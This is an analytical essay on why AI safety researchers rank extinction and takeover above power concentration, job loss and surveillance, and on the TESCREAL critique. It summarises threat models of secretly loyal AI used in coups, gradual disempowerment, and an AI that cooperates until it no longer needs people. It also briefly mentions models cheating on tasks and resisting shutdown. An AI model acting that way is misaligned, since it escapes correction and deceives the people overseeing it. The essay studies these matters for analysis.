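Someone who expects AGI within five years has an obvious reason to work on it now. Prunkl and Whittlestone think much of the disagreement about advanced AI is about whether large advances are possible soon. If progress is slow, people have time to solve today's problems before more advanced AI arrives. Prunkl and Whittlestone also note that people disagree about whether early work can achieve anything. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

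People can fear AI without expecting it to surpass humans soon. When the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's argument didn't assume it was imminent. But the answers at the February 2026 summit suggest that timelines do affect priorities.

Short timelines alone can't explain why a safety researcher would neglect unemployment. If AI can do nearly every job by 2031, mass unemployment is as urgent as AI takeover. Neglecting it makes more sense if the researcher also expects aligned AI to solve social problems soon afterwards, because the unemployment might then last only a few years.

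Expected timelines may not be a true rival to premise 3, because enthusiasm could shorten them. In Brauner and colleagues' survey, experts who thought the scenarios more likely to come true within ten years also tended to see greater benefits in them (a correlation of 0.40). The correlation between expectations and risk was too weak to be statistically significant. Experts may expect what they hope for, or those who expect rapid progress may have thought more about its uses. Expected timelines can also shorten without growing hope, as Yudkowsky's did even as his confidence fell.

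If enthusiasm affects priorities by leading people to expect advanced AI sooner, comparing only enthusiasts and sceptics who share a forecast would hide that effect. A better study would record students' optimism before they had read much about AI and then, several years later, ask about their forecasts and priorities.

### What each explanation predicts

Deferral to AI and personal wealth come closest to predicting the skew that critics describe, but only deferral depends on being hopeful about technology. More than one explanation could be true. For example, a donor might give money in the hope that AI will solve social problems, while researchers take it because they need a salary. The table shows how much attention each explanation predicts for each danger.

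| Explanation | Extinction and AI takeover | Power concentration | Loss of work | Surveillance | Observation that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a vast future | High | High if permanent | Low | Low unless it makes tyranny permanent | People who give little weight to future lives rank extinction lower, even with the same forecasts |
| Affect heuristic | Low | Low | Low | Low | Researchers who grow fonder of AI worry less about all its dangers |
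| Cultural cognition, among people who distrust the state | Low if the remedy is regulation | High for governments, low for companies | Low | High for the state | Worry rises when the proposed remedy doesn't involve government |
| Deferral to aligned AI | High | Low unless it arrives too early for AI to help | Low | Low unless it helps a regime last | Researchers who doubt that AI can solve social problems give those problems more attention |
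| Preference for technical problems | High for alignment, low for treaties | High for AI that refuses illegal orders, low for politics | Low | High for privacy software, low for police powers | Researchers favour technical projects even when they are advising other people or giving away money |
| Technical training | Less worry than the public, but technical work by those who do worry | Little work outside computing | Little work | Mostly work on privacy software | Economists and lawyers who join the field choose other topics, despite sharing its fears |
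| Employment at AI companies | High for controlling models, low for halting development | Low for the companies' own power | Low | Low where the company sells the technology | Researchers change topic after joining or leaving a company |
| Donor demand | High while donors favour it | Rises with funding | Rises with funding | Rises with funding | Topics change after new grants, while researchers' stated worries stay the same |
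| Wealth and demographics | High among the wealthy | Low unless it threatens their property | Low | Low | Priorities vary with income or sex among people who share values and forecasts |
| Short timelines | High | High | High | Lower for existing systems | Researchers who change their date for AGI then change their priorities |

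## How power concentration, work and surveillance entered the field

The AI safety community's priorities have changed quickly. If a lasting enthusiasm for technology set them, they should stay much the same as long as the community has the same members. 80,000 Hours published the first version of *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by Rose Hadshar (2025), in April 2025. By January 2026 it ranked power concentration second among the world's problems, behind power-seeking AI, in a list that Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted. Job loss also gained attention in 2025, mainly as a way for people to lose their influence permanently, and researchers discussed surveillance as a tool that could make a dictatorship last. Safety researchers mostly took up the extreme forms of these three harms and left the everyday forms to others.

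The change counts against only the crudest version of premise 3, because organisations replace their staff and people with fixed values change priorities when the facts change. 80,000 Hours, for example, began with global health and moved on to pandemics and AI, but co-founder Benjamin Todd recounts in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that it looked throughout for problems that were big, solvable and neglected. A subtler version of premise 3 could still be true, in which techno-optimism determines which form of a harm researchers notice. The topics also weren't entirely new, since Dafoe's 2018 governance agenda had already named all three.

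### From monopolies to coups

Hadshar's guide to power concentration is about a future in which a few people make all the important decisions. Competition lawyers are familiar with a more everyday form, in which a company buys its rivals, raises its prices and hires lobbyists. The guide begins with present inequalities. More than 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, three men own about $1 trillion between them, and most of the world's population can't vote in a free and fair election. Hadshar calls this a problem in its own right, but points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%.

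A scenario about an invented company, Apex AI, illustrates how that could happen. In 2029 its AI learns to do AI research as well as human scientists, and each generation of systems quickly builds a better one. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a secret council, where Apex holds three of the nine seats and supplies the AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's systems, predict economic collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could seize the council openly, but they have no need to because it already makes the decisions they want.

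That merger would be familiar to a competition lawyer, but the story is more about losing one of the last checks on the executives than about prices.

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, examines a more direct route to power. Coups usually need many people, because soldiers have to obey and officials have to keep working. Hadshar's guide explains how AI could remove that need:

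1. The armed forces replace people with AI systems, perhaps in a hurry because they fear a rival country.
2. A small group gains control of the systems. A president might order developers to make them obey him rather than the law. A company's leaders might secretly train a model to serve them, and that model could pass its loyalty on to later models. A country with far better hackers might break into the systems.
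3. The group uses the systems to seize the government. No soldier can refuse, and the force can be small. In several past coups, a few battalions succeeded by persuading other forces not to intervene.
4. The new rulers use AI to stay in power. Strikes and uprisings can't hurt a regime whose economy and army run without people, and AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after his death.

Hadshar accepts that these scenarios may sound far-fetched, and that control of one government is still a long way from control of the world.

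The earlier version of the guide, 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, recommends military systems that refuse to take part in coups and require several independent authorisations for extreme actions. The later version adds audits for secret loyalties and better security at AI companies. Safety researchers already knew how to do much of this work. An audit that can find a model secretly serving its maker might also find one secretly pursuing its own goals. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a human coup would also make AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust their AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it. A researcher who already feared AI takeover could therefore start working on coups without changing many methods or beliefs.

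The two fears can also conflict. An AI developer with no competitors would have less reason to neglect safety, and fewer people would have access to systems that could help make biological weapons. Hadshar thinks it is unclear whether concentrated power would reduce or increase the other dangers of AI overall.

Hadshar focuses on extreme concentrations of power partly because they are neglected. Governments, courts, universities and campaigners already do a lot of work on moderate ones. Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on the extreme kind and, as of September 2025, one public round of grants, worth $4 million. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar describes the guide as one of the only write-ups of the overall risk. The guide still advises most readers to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, partly because publicity could give ambitious people ideas or start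 a scramble for power.

### Lost jobs and lost influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how the everyday forms of lost work, such as redundancies and smaller pay rises, could lead to the extreme form, gradual disempowerment. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Farmers and baristas provide coffee because they want to earn money, so they don't have to care about the people who drink it. Those people can pay for it because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, people lose their wages, and companies lose much of their reason to make what people want.

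Governments similarly depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators can't ignore the population completely. A state funded by taxes on AI companies, with an automated army and civil service, would lose less by taking away people's rights.

Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Workers stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes employers more likely to use AI. Companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying against laws that would protect workers. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have less and less say over the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't meet their basic needs. This could happen without any AI plotting against people, so Kulveit and colleagues think aligning each system with its designers'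 intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues also say that deliberate misuse and abrupt action by misaligned AI have motivated most work on existential risk from AI. This account from inside the field supports premise 2. They argue for studying job loss because it could lead to permanent disempowerment, and perhaps extinction. They may have chosen this argument because lost wages don't interest them for their own sake, or because they knew their readers cared most about existential risk.

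In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. At first, most companies in this scenario dismiss no one but hire fewer beginners. As the systems improve, companies stop hiring beginners, then lay off junior staff and managers, until only the top executives remain. Some companies eventually replace the executives too, a stage that Drago and Laine describe as their most speculative. They call the process pyramid replacement and expect regulation, unions and sceptical managers to slow it.

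The curse describes what happens to people whom nobody needs to employ. Drago and Laine compare it to the resource curse, in which governments that live on oil or minerals have little reason to educate or protect their citizens. The comparison gives some grounds for hope. They quote research on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Norway, already a stable democracy when it found oil, became rich from it without impoverishing anyone, and many of the countries that will use AI most are also democracies. Drago and Laine think the new curse will be stronger, because oil states still need people to run the army and the ministries and will eventually run out of oil.

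They mainly fear powerful people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that power may pass to AI systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Someone who expected the technology to stall would have little reason to fear either outcome, and the same is true of an AI takeover.

The idea that job losses could lead to disempowerment is now part of the field's ordinary literature. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford to survive. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to AI safety, has recorded Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse (Sections 1-3)* as part of a series of course readings. Its students may therefore now encounter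 an argument about entry-level jobs.

### What the companies' economists study

Economists, including some at AI companies, have given more attention to ordinary unemployment and wages. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* estimated how much of each occupation's work people already do with the company's model Claude, giving more weight to tasks that Claude does alone. Computer programmers were the most exposed, with 75% of their tasks covered, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no measurable exposure. Since late 2022, unemployment had not risen detectably faster among the most exposed quarter of workers than among those with no exposure. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point.

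People aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in a highly exposed occupation. The result was barely statistically significant, and some of them may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to university instead.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, as Drago and Laine's account would predict. By August, AI agents there were working six hours for each hour that employees worked. But a fast-growing AI company may not be representative of other employers.

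AI may slow wage growth before it reduces employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for an investment company, combined Anthropic's usage data with American pay records. They found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The fall was concentrated among low earners, whose pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown might have happened without AI.

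Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs (Axios, *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026). According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026), the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he saw no significant impact on the American labour market. Both men could be right despite Lichtenberg's headline, because Amodei was talking about the future.

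McCrory's team has since modelled three possible futures, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the results for 2030. In the mildest, AI adds 1.6% to GDP and barely affects jobs. In the middle one, it adds 8.3% and unemployment reaches 4.6%. In the most extreme, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work, GDP is 32% larger and unemployment is nearly 12%. The technical report describes these as scenarios rather than predictions, and Anthropic attaches no probabilities to them.

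The critics' explanation doesn't easily account for Amodei, who has high hopes for AI but has also warned prominently about lost jobs. In June his company, Anthropic, published a plan to address AI's effects on work and pledged $350 million towards solutions, according to Gizmodo's *What happens if AI causes 25% unemployment?* By comparison, Coefficient gave about $409 million to its main catastrophic-risk funds in 2025. But Anthropic also has commercial reasons to look responsible about jobs, and although it employs economists, its safety researchers don't necessarily study wages.

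OpenAI has an economics team too, but four people told WIRED that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes the WIRED article, including OpenAI's reply that it had only widened the team's scope. At least two employees left, partly because of this reluctance. One of them, Tom Cunningham, now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models threaten public safety, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

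Pressure to study jobs has also come from outside the field. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers urged governments to prioritise research on AI's economic effects. The signatories included Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Daron Acemoglu, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Those three are not usually described as transhumanists, but the letter they signed predicted a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", so people can evidently expect AI to change the world and still put work first.

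### Surveillance as a way to keep power

AI safety researchers have taken up surveillance less than power concentration or work. The AI ethics community does most of the research on everyday surveillance, such as when a warehouse times its workers' breaks or police arrest the wrong man for shoplifting because of a face recognition error. Safety researchers usually discuss surveillance as a tool a government could use to make itself impossible to remove.

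Kulveit and colleagues describe how that could happen. A government depends on police officers, spies and soldiers, who can refuse orders or let an uprising succeed, so it can't mistreat them or their families too badly. AI could do much of their work, watch far more people than human officers can, and predict a protest early enough to prevent it. The public might welcome this at first because crime and corruption would fall. But people would lose revolution as a last resort, and elections might continue without giving them much control.

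On this account, surveillance matters because it removes a check on power. The warehouse worker's humiliation and the wrongful arrest play no part in the argument, and someone could accept it without objecting to either. *AI-enabled power grabs* likewise refers readers to a separate 80,000 Hours profile on stable totalitarianism, a dictatorship that might last indefinitely.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Luke Drago discusses the privacy risks of AI training alongside the replacement of workers. His company, Workshop Labs, is trying to build AI that protects its users' data. An employer that records how its staff do their jobs could use the recordings to train AI to replace them, so for Drago, surveillance and lost work are closely connected.

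### Why priorities moved

Hutchinson's 2026 post on the EA Forum gives several reasons why longtermists have become more worried about non-extinction risks, particularly extreme power concentration. One is progress in alignment. Ten years ago, it seemed plausible that AI systems would fail to understand human goals at all. Today's models can usually work out what someone wants from a short, vague request, and when they misbehave, it is often in ways people can understand, such as cheating to complete a task. More people also work on alignment now, so an extra researcher may achieve less.

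The pace of AI is another reason. If a system had become superintelligent within days, nobody would have had time to plan how to use it. If progress had been very slow, governments could have adapted. At today's pace, ambitious people may have time to prepare to seize power before institutions can stop them. Hutchinson also thinks the US government has become more hostile to safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers.

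All three reasons concern facts and forecasts, and they could persuade someone whose values and feelings about technology had never changed. The argument about alignment also contradicts the critics' prediction. Someone who becomes more confident that people can control AI has more reason to ask which people will control it, so this kind of optimism shifts concern from extinction towards human tyranny.

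But Hutchinson distrusts some of the shift because it may also have social causes. The turmoil on OpenAI's board made people more aware that some in AI seemed focused on gaining power, although they may have behaved no worse than one should have expected. American politics has become more divided, which makes protecting democracy feel urgent. Many newcomers to the AI debate don't share longtermist values and find tyranny more plausible than extinction, so longtermists may emphasise tyranny, perhaps unconsciously, to keep them as allies. Hutchinson now gives somewhat higher priority to risks that wouldn't cause extinction, but worries about deferring to the community's mood.

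If these social causes explain much of the change, the field has followed fashion, which would be a bias on the definition used here. That bias would differ from the one critics allege, and it would have moved priorities in the direction they wanted. New recruits also weaken the test, because some of the change may come from people who never shared the founders' commitments.

### The safety community's own power

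People who worry about concentrated power sometimes include the AI safety community among its causes. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, made this argument from inside the field. He called the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members intend. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, tries to shape the values of AI systems, recruits students, and favours people who share its worries when it hires or makes grants. It also tries to keep some research and models private. Ngo doesn't accuse its members of selfishness, and he accepts that nobody can achieve much without gaining some power.

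Ngo thinks safety researchers seek power more than most advocacy groups do, for three reasons. They judge actions mainly by their results, and power is useful for almost any result. They also feel short of time, and they focus on persuading elites. Ngo doesn't measure any of this against, say, the environmental movement, so the comparison is only his impression. None of his three reasons is enthusiasm for technology, though critics might suspect that people who expect superintelligence are especially likely to feel short of time.

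Ngo expects resistance because people judge a group by how much power it gains as well as by its arguments. He sees this resistance in complaints about secrecy and billionaire donors, in AI ethics researchers' questions about whose values AI will follow, and in the movement for open, faster AI development. He also expects that as control of AI becomes more valuable, more people who are good at winning power struggles will compete for it. He recommends informing the public, building institutions that prevent any group from gaining too much power, and helping competent decision-makers even if they aren't yet worried about AI.

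One reader replied that the community could also get better at winning power struggles, which the reader acknowledged would be uncooperative but thought worth pursuing to some degree. Another doubted Ngo's advice about competence, saying that people who dismiss AI risk probably lack some important kind of judgement. Ngo agreed that this seemed true but said that people who take the risk seriously usually lack other skills. In his view, skill at taking abstract ideas seriously tends to trade off against skill at acting in complicated, fast-moving situations.

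His argument suggests a reason the field might have been slow to study concentrated power. A plan to let one careful laboratory or government project build AI first appeals to people who fear a reckless race, but it also creates the kind of organisation that Hadshar's guide warns about. To avoid this conflict, Drago and Laine propose protecting society against AI catastrophes directly, for example through better biosecurity, so that governments have less reason to centralise AI. They also want ordinary people to have access to AI and more control over institutions. One reader complained that Hadshar's guide had left out another option, a ban on superintelligence. The reply was that even weaker AI could concentrate power dangerously, so a ban might have to start much earlier.

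### Severity or a love of technology

Gradual disempowerment describes a future in which technology succeeds. In its milder form, the economy grows quickly, inventions multiply and people may live as comfortably as they do now. Kulveit and colleagues still consider it an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct the economy's resources towards their own ends. If techno-optimism determined the form of harm that researchers noticed, they should be relaxed about such a future and worry instead about ones in which technology fails. Kulveit and colleagues cite Ord for the idea of lost potential, so the concept of existential risk has clearly influenced them, but their reason for concern doesn't depend on space settlement or digital minds.

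80,000 Hours names 13 problems on its menu of core problems and emerging priorities. They include extreme power concentration and gradual disempowerment, but not technological stagnation, unemployment or surveillance. They also include factory farming and global health, which cause enormous suffering now but don't threaten to end civilisation, so a problem doesn't have to threaten civilisation to be included. Unemployment may be missing because many other people already work on it, or because the organisation's editors think it does less damage.

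In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, nearly 12% of American workers, or roughly 20 million people, would be unemployed in 2030. Someone who ranked dangers by the suffering they cause would take that very seriously, even if the economy recovered ten years later. But the safety literature on work is mostly about losses that people could never reverse. Safety researchers seem to choose dangers for their permanence as well as their severity, and that preference comes more from longtermism than from techno-optimism.

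People who care only about permanent harms still have reason to watch everyday ones, because a lasting tyranny could begin with a merger or a police contract. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil. They would take a rise in the corporate tax share towards Norway's oil share as a sign that governments are coming to depend less on their citizens.

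## Whether the priority is a bias or a reasoned judgement

Premise 4 is that safety researchers are mistaken to put extinction and AI takeover first. Critics often argue for it from the history of the idea, but that history can't show how dangerous AI is. Their stronger arguments are that extinction is unlikely, or that worrying about it takes attention away from other harms, though the evidence on both points is thin. People with the same evidence can reasonably disagree about whether extinction or concentrated power should come first.

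### What the critics claim

In 2024, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, published the best-known attack on the origins of AI safety. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of settling and redesigning the universe), Rationalism (a movement for clearer thinking that grew up around Yudkowsky), effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the institute that Gebru founded, traces the ideals behind the drive to build AGI back to Anglo-American eugenics. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres cites Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres also points out that Bostrom's existential risks include the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children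 than others.

Silva and Oduro use this history to explain why safety researchers so rarely study racism. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the prosperous white man as if he were humanity in general. On this view, a threat to him counts as a catastrophe, while harm to Black people counts only as bias.

Critics also say these ideas do harm. DAIR argues that the movement to build AGI produces systems that hurt marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that it uses the language of safety to avoid accountability. Torres fears what people might do for the sake of an enormous future. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent AGI, he answered that enough people should survive to rebuild the population, because that would still leave a chance of reaching the stars.

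Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that governments have accepted some risk of nuclear war since 1945, and that Torres's own proposal to halt AI research would also have to be backed by force. This is a fair defence of a treaty but a weaker one of Yudkowsky's answer, which judges a nuclear war mainly by whether civilisation could recover from it.

We can't infer from the history or the harm whether extinction is likely. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. AI does none of these on its own. It depends on people for chips and electricity, so a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive, at least until machines could run the mines, power stations and factories. Richards and his colleagues think automating all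 this would take a long time and give people many chances to intervene. They call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely", though not impossible.

Their argument is a better explanation of why a takeover might be delayed than of why it wouldn't happen. An AI system that needed people for twenty years could cooperate until it no longer needed them. The chances to intervene are useful only if people notice the danger and are able to stop, and companies competing to automate may not be. But Richards and his colleagues are at least addressing the right question, because if they are correct, extinction should rank lower whatever anyone thinks of transhumanism. *Humanity in the Age of AI* similarly examines in turn the claims that AI will rapidly improve itself, become superintelligent and turn out lethally misaligned.

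AlgorithmWatch's position paper is mainly about method. Loi and colleagues accuse people who worry about superintelligence of technological determinism, which means treating its arrival as a given rather than as something governments could prevent. The charge fits some executives well, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky, whom Loi and colleagues use as an example of a pessimistic determinist. In the article they cite, he demands that governments shut AI development down, which would make little sense if he thought superintelligence was inevitable.

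Loi and colleagues also object to false precision. A coin has a measurable frequency of landing heads, but the probability of extinction from AI is only somebody's judgement. If people multiply even a 1% guess by an almost infinite number of future lives, the result outweighs any present harm. This is a good reason to distrust calculations that depend on tiny probabilities, but not to think the danger is small, because a person who can't estimate a risk can't call it negligible either. Loi and colleagues themselves judge how plausible such risks are when they say that human rights violations could lead to the collapse of civilisation about as plausibly as misaligned AI could.

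Their point about neutrality is harder to answer. Putting extinction first seems less politically neutral than it looks, because the calculations leave out dignity and justice, which many people don't think can be added up. People who agree that extinction would be bad may also mean different things by it. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres distinguishes between the end of our species and the end of our species without any successors. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as willing to sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, though Yudkowsky added that nobody faces this choice.

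Most people who want to prevent extinction would presumably refuse that trade, so the public has good reason to ask who would decide what comes after a safe superintelligence. Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding their agenda, although their book's website openly advocates human enhancement. Both sides want to prevent an AI from killing everyone and creating nothing of value, so their disagreement about successors is no reason to worry less about that outcome.

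### From origins to error

Some AI ethics researchers go further and treat the origins as a reason to reject the conclusions. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports their view that the TESCREAL ideologies undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of alignment research. The intellectual half of this is a debunking argument, which tries to discredit a belief by explaining why people hold it:

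1. Safety researchers believe that AI threatens human extinction because of a techno-utopian ideology.
2. That ideology would lead them to this belief whether or not it was true.
3. Their belief therefore lacks support.

Torres's own account makes the first step difficult to defend, because an ideology that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share can't explain why only Yudkowsky expects extinction. Torres includes both in the TESCREAL movement. At the public discussion recorded in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that the movement's "doomers" and "accelerationists" want much the same future and differ mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone.

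Techno-optimism might explain the assumptions the two men share. Brennan accepts that both think the human mind isn't unique, that the future will become very strange very quickly, and that AI is among the most important technologies. A critic could try to debunk those assumptions instead. But people can also test some of them by watching what new AI systems can do.

Torres's own views also complicate the argument. Torres rejects transhumanism, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and believes nobody is close to building one, yet agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Torres spent years in the longtermist movement and may have picked up the belief there. But Torres has since abandoned most of what the movement taught and kept this belief, so it doesn't seem to depend on the ideology.

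The second step requires the ideology to be insensitive to the truth, but an ideology can lead someone to a question without determining the answer. A transhumanist might start reading about superintelligence in the hope of living forever, then be frightened by an experiment in which a model resists being switched off. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* makes a comparable point about ethics. An explanation that mentions only the causes of a belief is incomplete if the person also recognised good reasons for it, as people do when they accept a theorem.

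Failed predictions give critics better evidence for this step. Torres recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to kill everyone by 2010, and his own team to build a superintelligence around then. Such mistakes are evidence that a forecaster's methods were unreliable, which an ancestor's membership of a eugenics society is not. These failures count most against Yudkowsky's dates, less against the claim that people don't know how to control a superintelligence, and very little against forecasters who never shared his methods.

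Even if both steps succeeded, the belief could still be true. The philosopher Guy Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx's theory of alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. If it did, readers would still have to find fault with Marx's reasons before rejecting the theory. Dismissing a claim simply because of its origin is the genetic fallacy.

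Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, combines the two kinds of criticism. He argues that software built to pursue a fixed goal has no way to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. The objection is legitimate, and so is the reply that domination needn't be the purpose, because control over people and resources could help an AI achieve almost any goal. Grba then blames the weakness of speculation about AI domination largely on its techno-utopian slant, but this diagnosis has no bearing on whether his objection is sound.

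### When origins matter

How someone came to hold a belief matters when the belief has no independent support, or when we have to take their word for it. Suppose a neighbour warns that a bridge is about to collapse, and you know that he hates the mayor who built it. His motive is good grounds for ignoring the warning if he has no other reason for giving it, but the motive no longer matters if he shows you a cracked beam.

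The fear of extinction is somewhere in between. Anyone can examine the arguments and experiments, but no one can derive from them a figure like the median of 25% at the 2026 summit. A reader who relies on that figure is trusting the people who gave it, so it matters that most of them came from one movement. The 5% median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers is more useful to an outsider because the organisers didn't choose people for their interest in existential risk. A 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad would still justify a great deal of work.

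The origins of people's views can also affect which arguments reach the public. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that develops the sceptical position systematically, although sceptics often appear in the press. The position may be hard to defend at length. People who consider a danger imaginary are also unlikely to spend years writing about it. If so, counting papers would overstate how much experts agree.

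The other half of the complaint is moral. If people in a movement still believe that some groups are less valuable than others, that is a reason not to let them decide what future AI should serve, even if they are right about the danger. But the evidence has to concern the people now in the field. Silva and Oduro tried to provide such evidence, and they said in advance which results would count against their claim. Of the 254 conference papers they found that focused on race, only three described racial harm in terms of safety. About 55% of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers in the study.

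That leaves roughly 114 papers on race among the 67,582 from conferences on machine learning and language processing, or fewer than two per thousand. Most of the 67,582 have nothing to do with AI safety. Technical researchers seldom study race, so we don't need the field's transhumanist origins to explain why safety researchers seldom do. Critics can fairly answer that a field that claims to protect humanity should do better than the rest of computer science.

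### Sceptics have motives too

Doubts about extinction also have causes. Marc Andreessen invests in technology companies. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of Richards's co-authors, is a vice president at Google, and they warn in their essay that fear of extinction could lead to regulation as strict as that of nuclear weapons research. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that the TESCREAL movement was "preventing me from doing my job". AI ethics researchers compete with safety researchers for funding and government attention, and many hold egalitarian views that make harm to disadvantaged groups especially important to them.

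A believer in AI takeover could use these facts to make the same three-step debunking argument, and it would fail for the same reasons. The Noema essay's other three authors work at Canadian universities, not Google. Its argument about mines and power stations would be just as good or bad if Google employees had written the whole essay.

A better reply to Andreessen examines his argument, as *Why They Disagree* (2025) does by breaking it into factual claims, definitions and value judgements. Andreessen thinks that warnings of extinction are untestable, and also contradictory, because they describe an AI clever enough to destroy the world and stupid enough to follow a rule blindly. His investments have no bearing on whether that description is contradictory. It probably isn't, since a system can be very good at achieving a goal that its makers specified badly. A tax lawyer, for example, can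 understand the purpose of a law perfectly well and still use its wording to defeat that purpose.

The complaint that the claims are untestable is partly right, because nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. But researchers can test whether current models deceive people or resist correction, and the results should make fears of extinction more or less plausible.

### Does extinction crowd out other dangers?

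The priority could also be a mistake because it distracts from present harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. Richards and colleagues explain how the distraction might happen. A government can pass only so many laws in a year, researchers have limited time, and people take cues from each other about what deserves attention. Rules designed for one danger can also make another harder to address. For instance, a ban on publishing powerful models might make it harder for a rogue system to emerge, but it could also protect the largest companies from competition.

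*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested one version of this claim. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

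Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points in the first study, whereas distraction would have lowered them. In the third study the rise was 0.12, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

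One result did suggest that reading about existential threats distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The larger third study didn't reproduce this drop. Ratings there rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Participants in every group of that study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

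The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Years of such headlines might have a different effect from one short reading. A rating scale also lets people call every danger serious, whereas a senator with time for one bill or a foundation with one grant left has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study people in that position.

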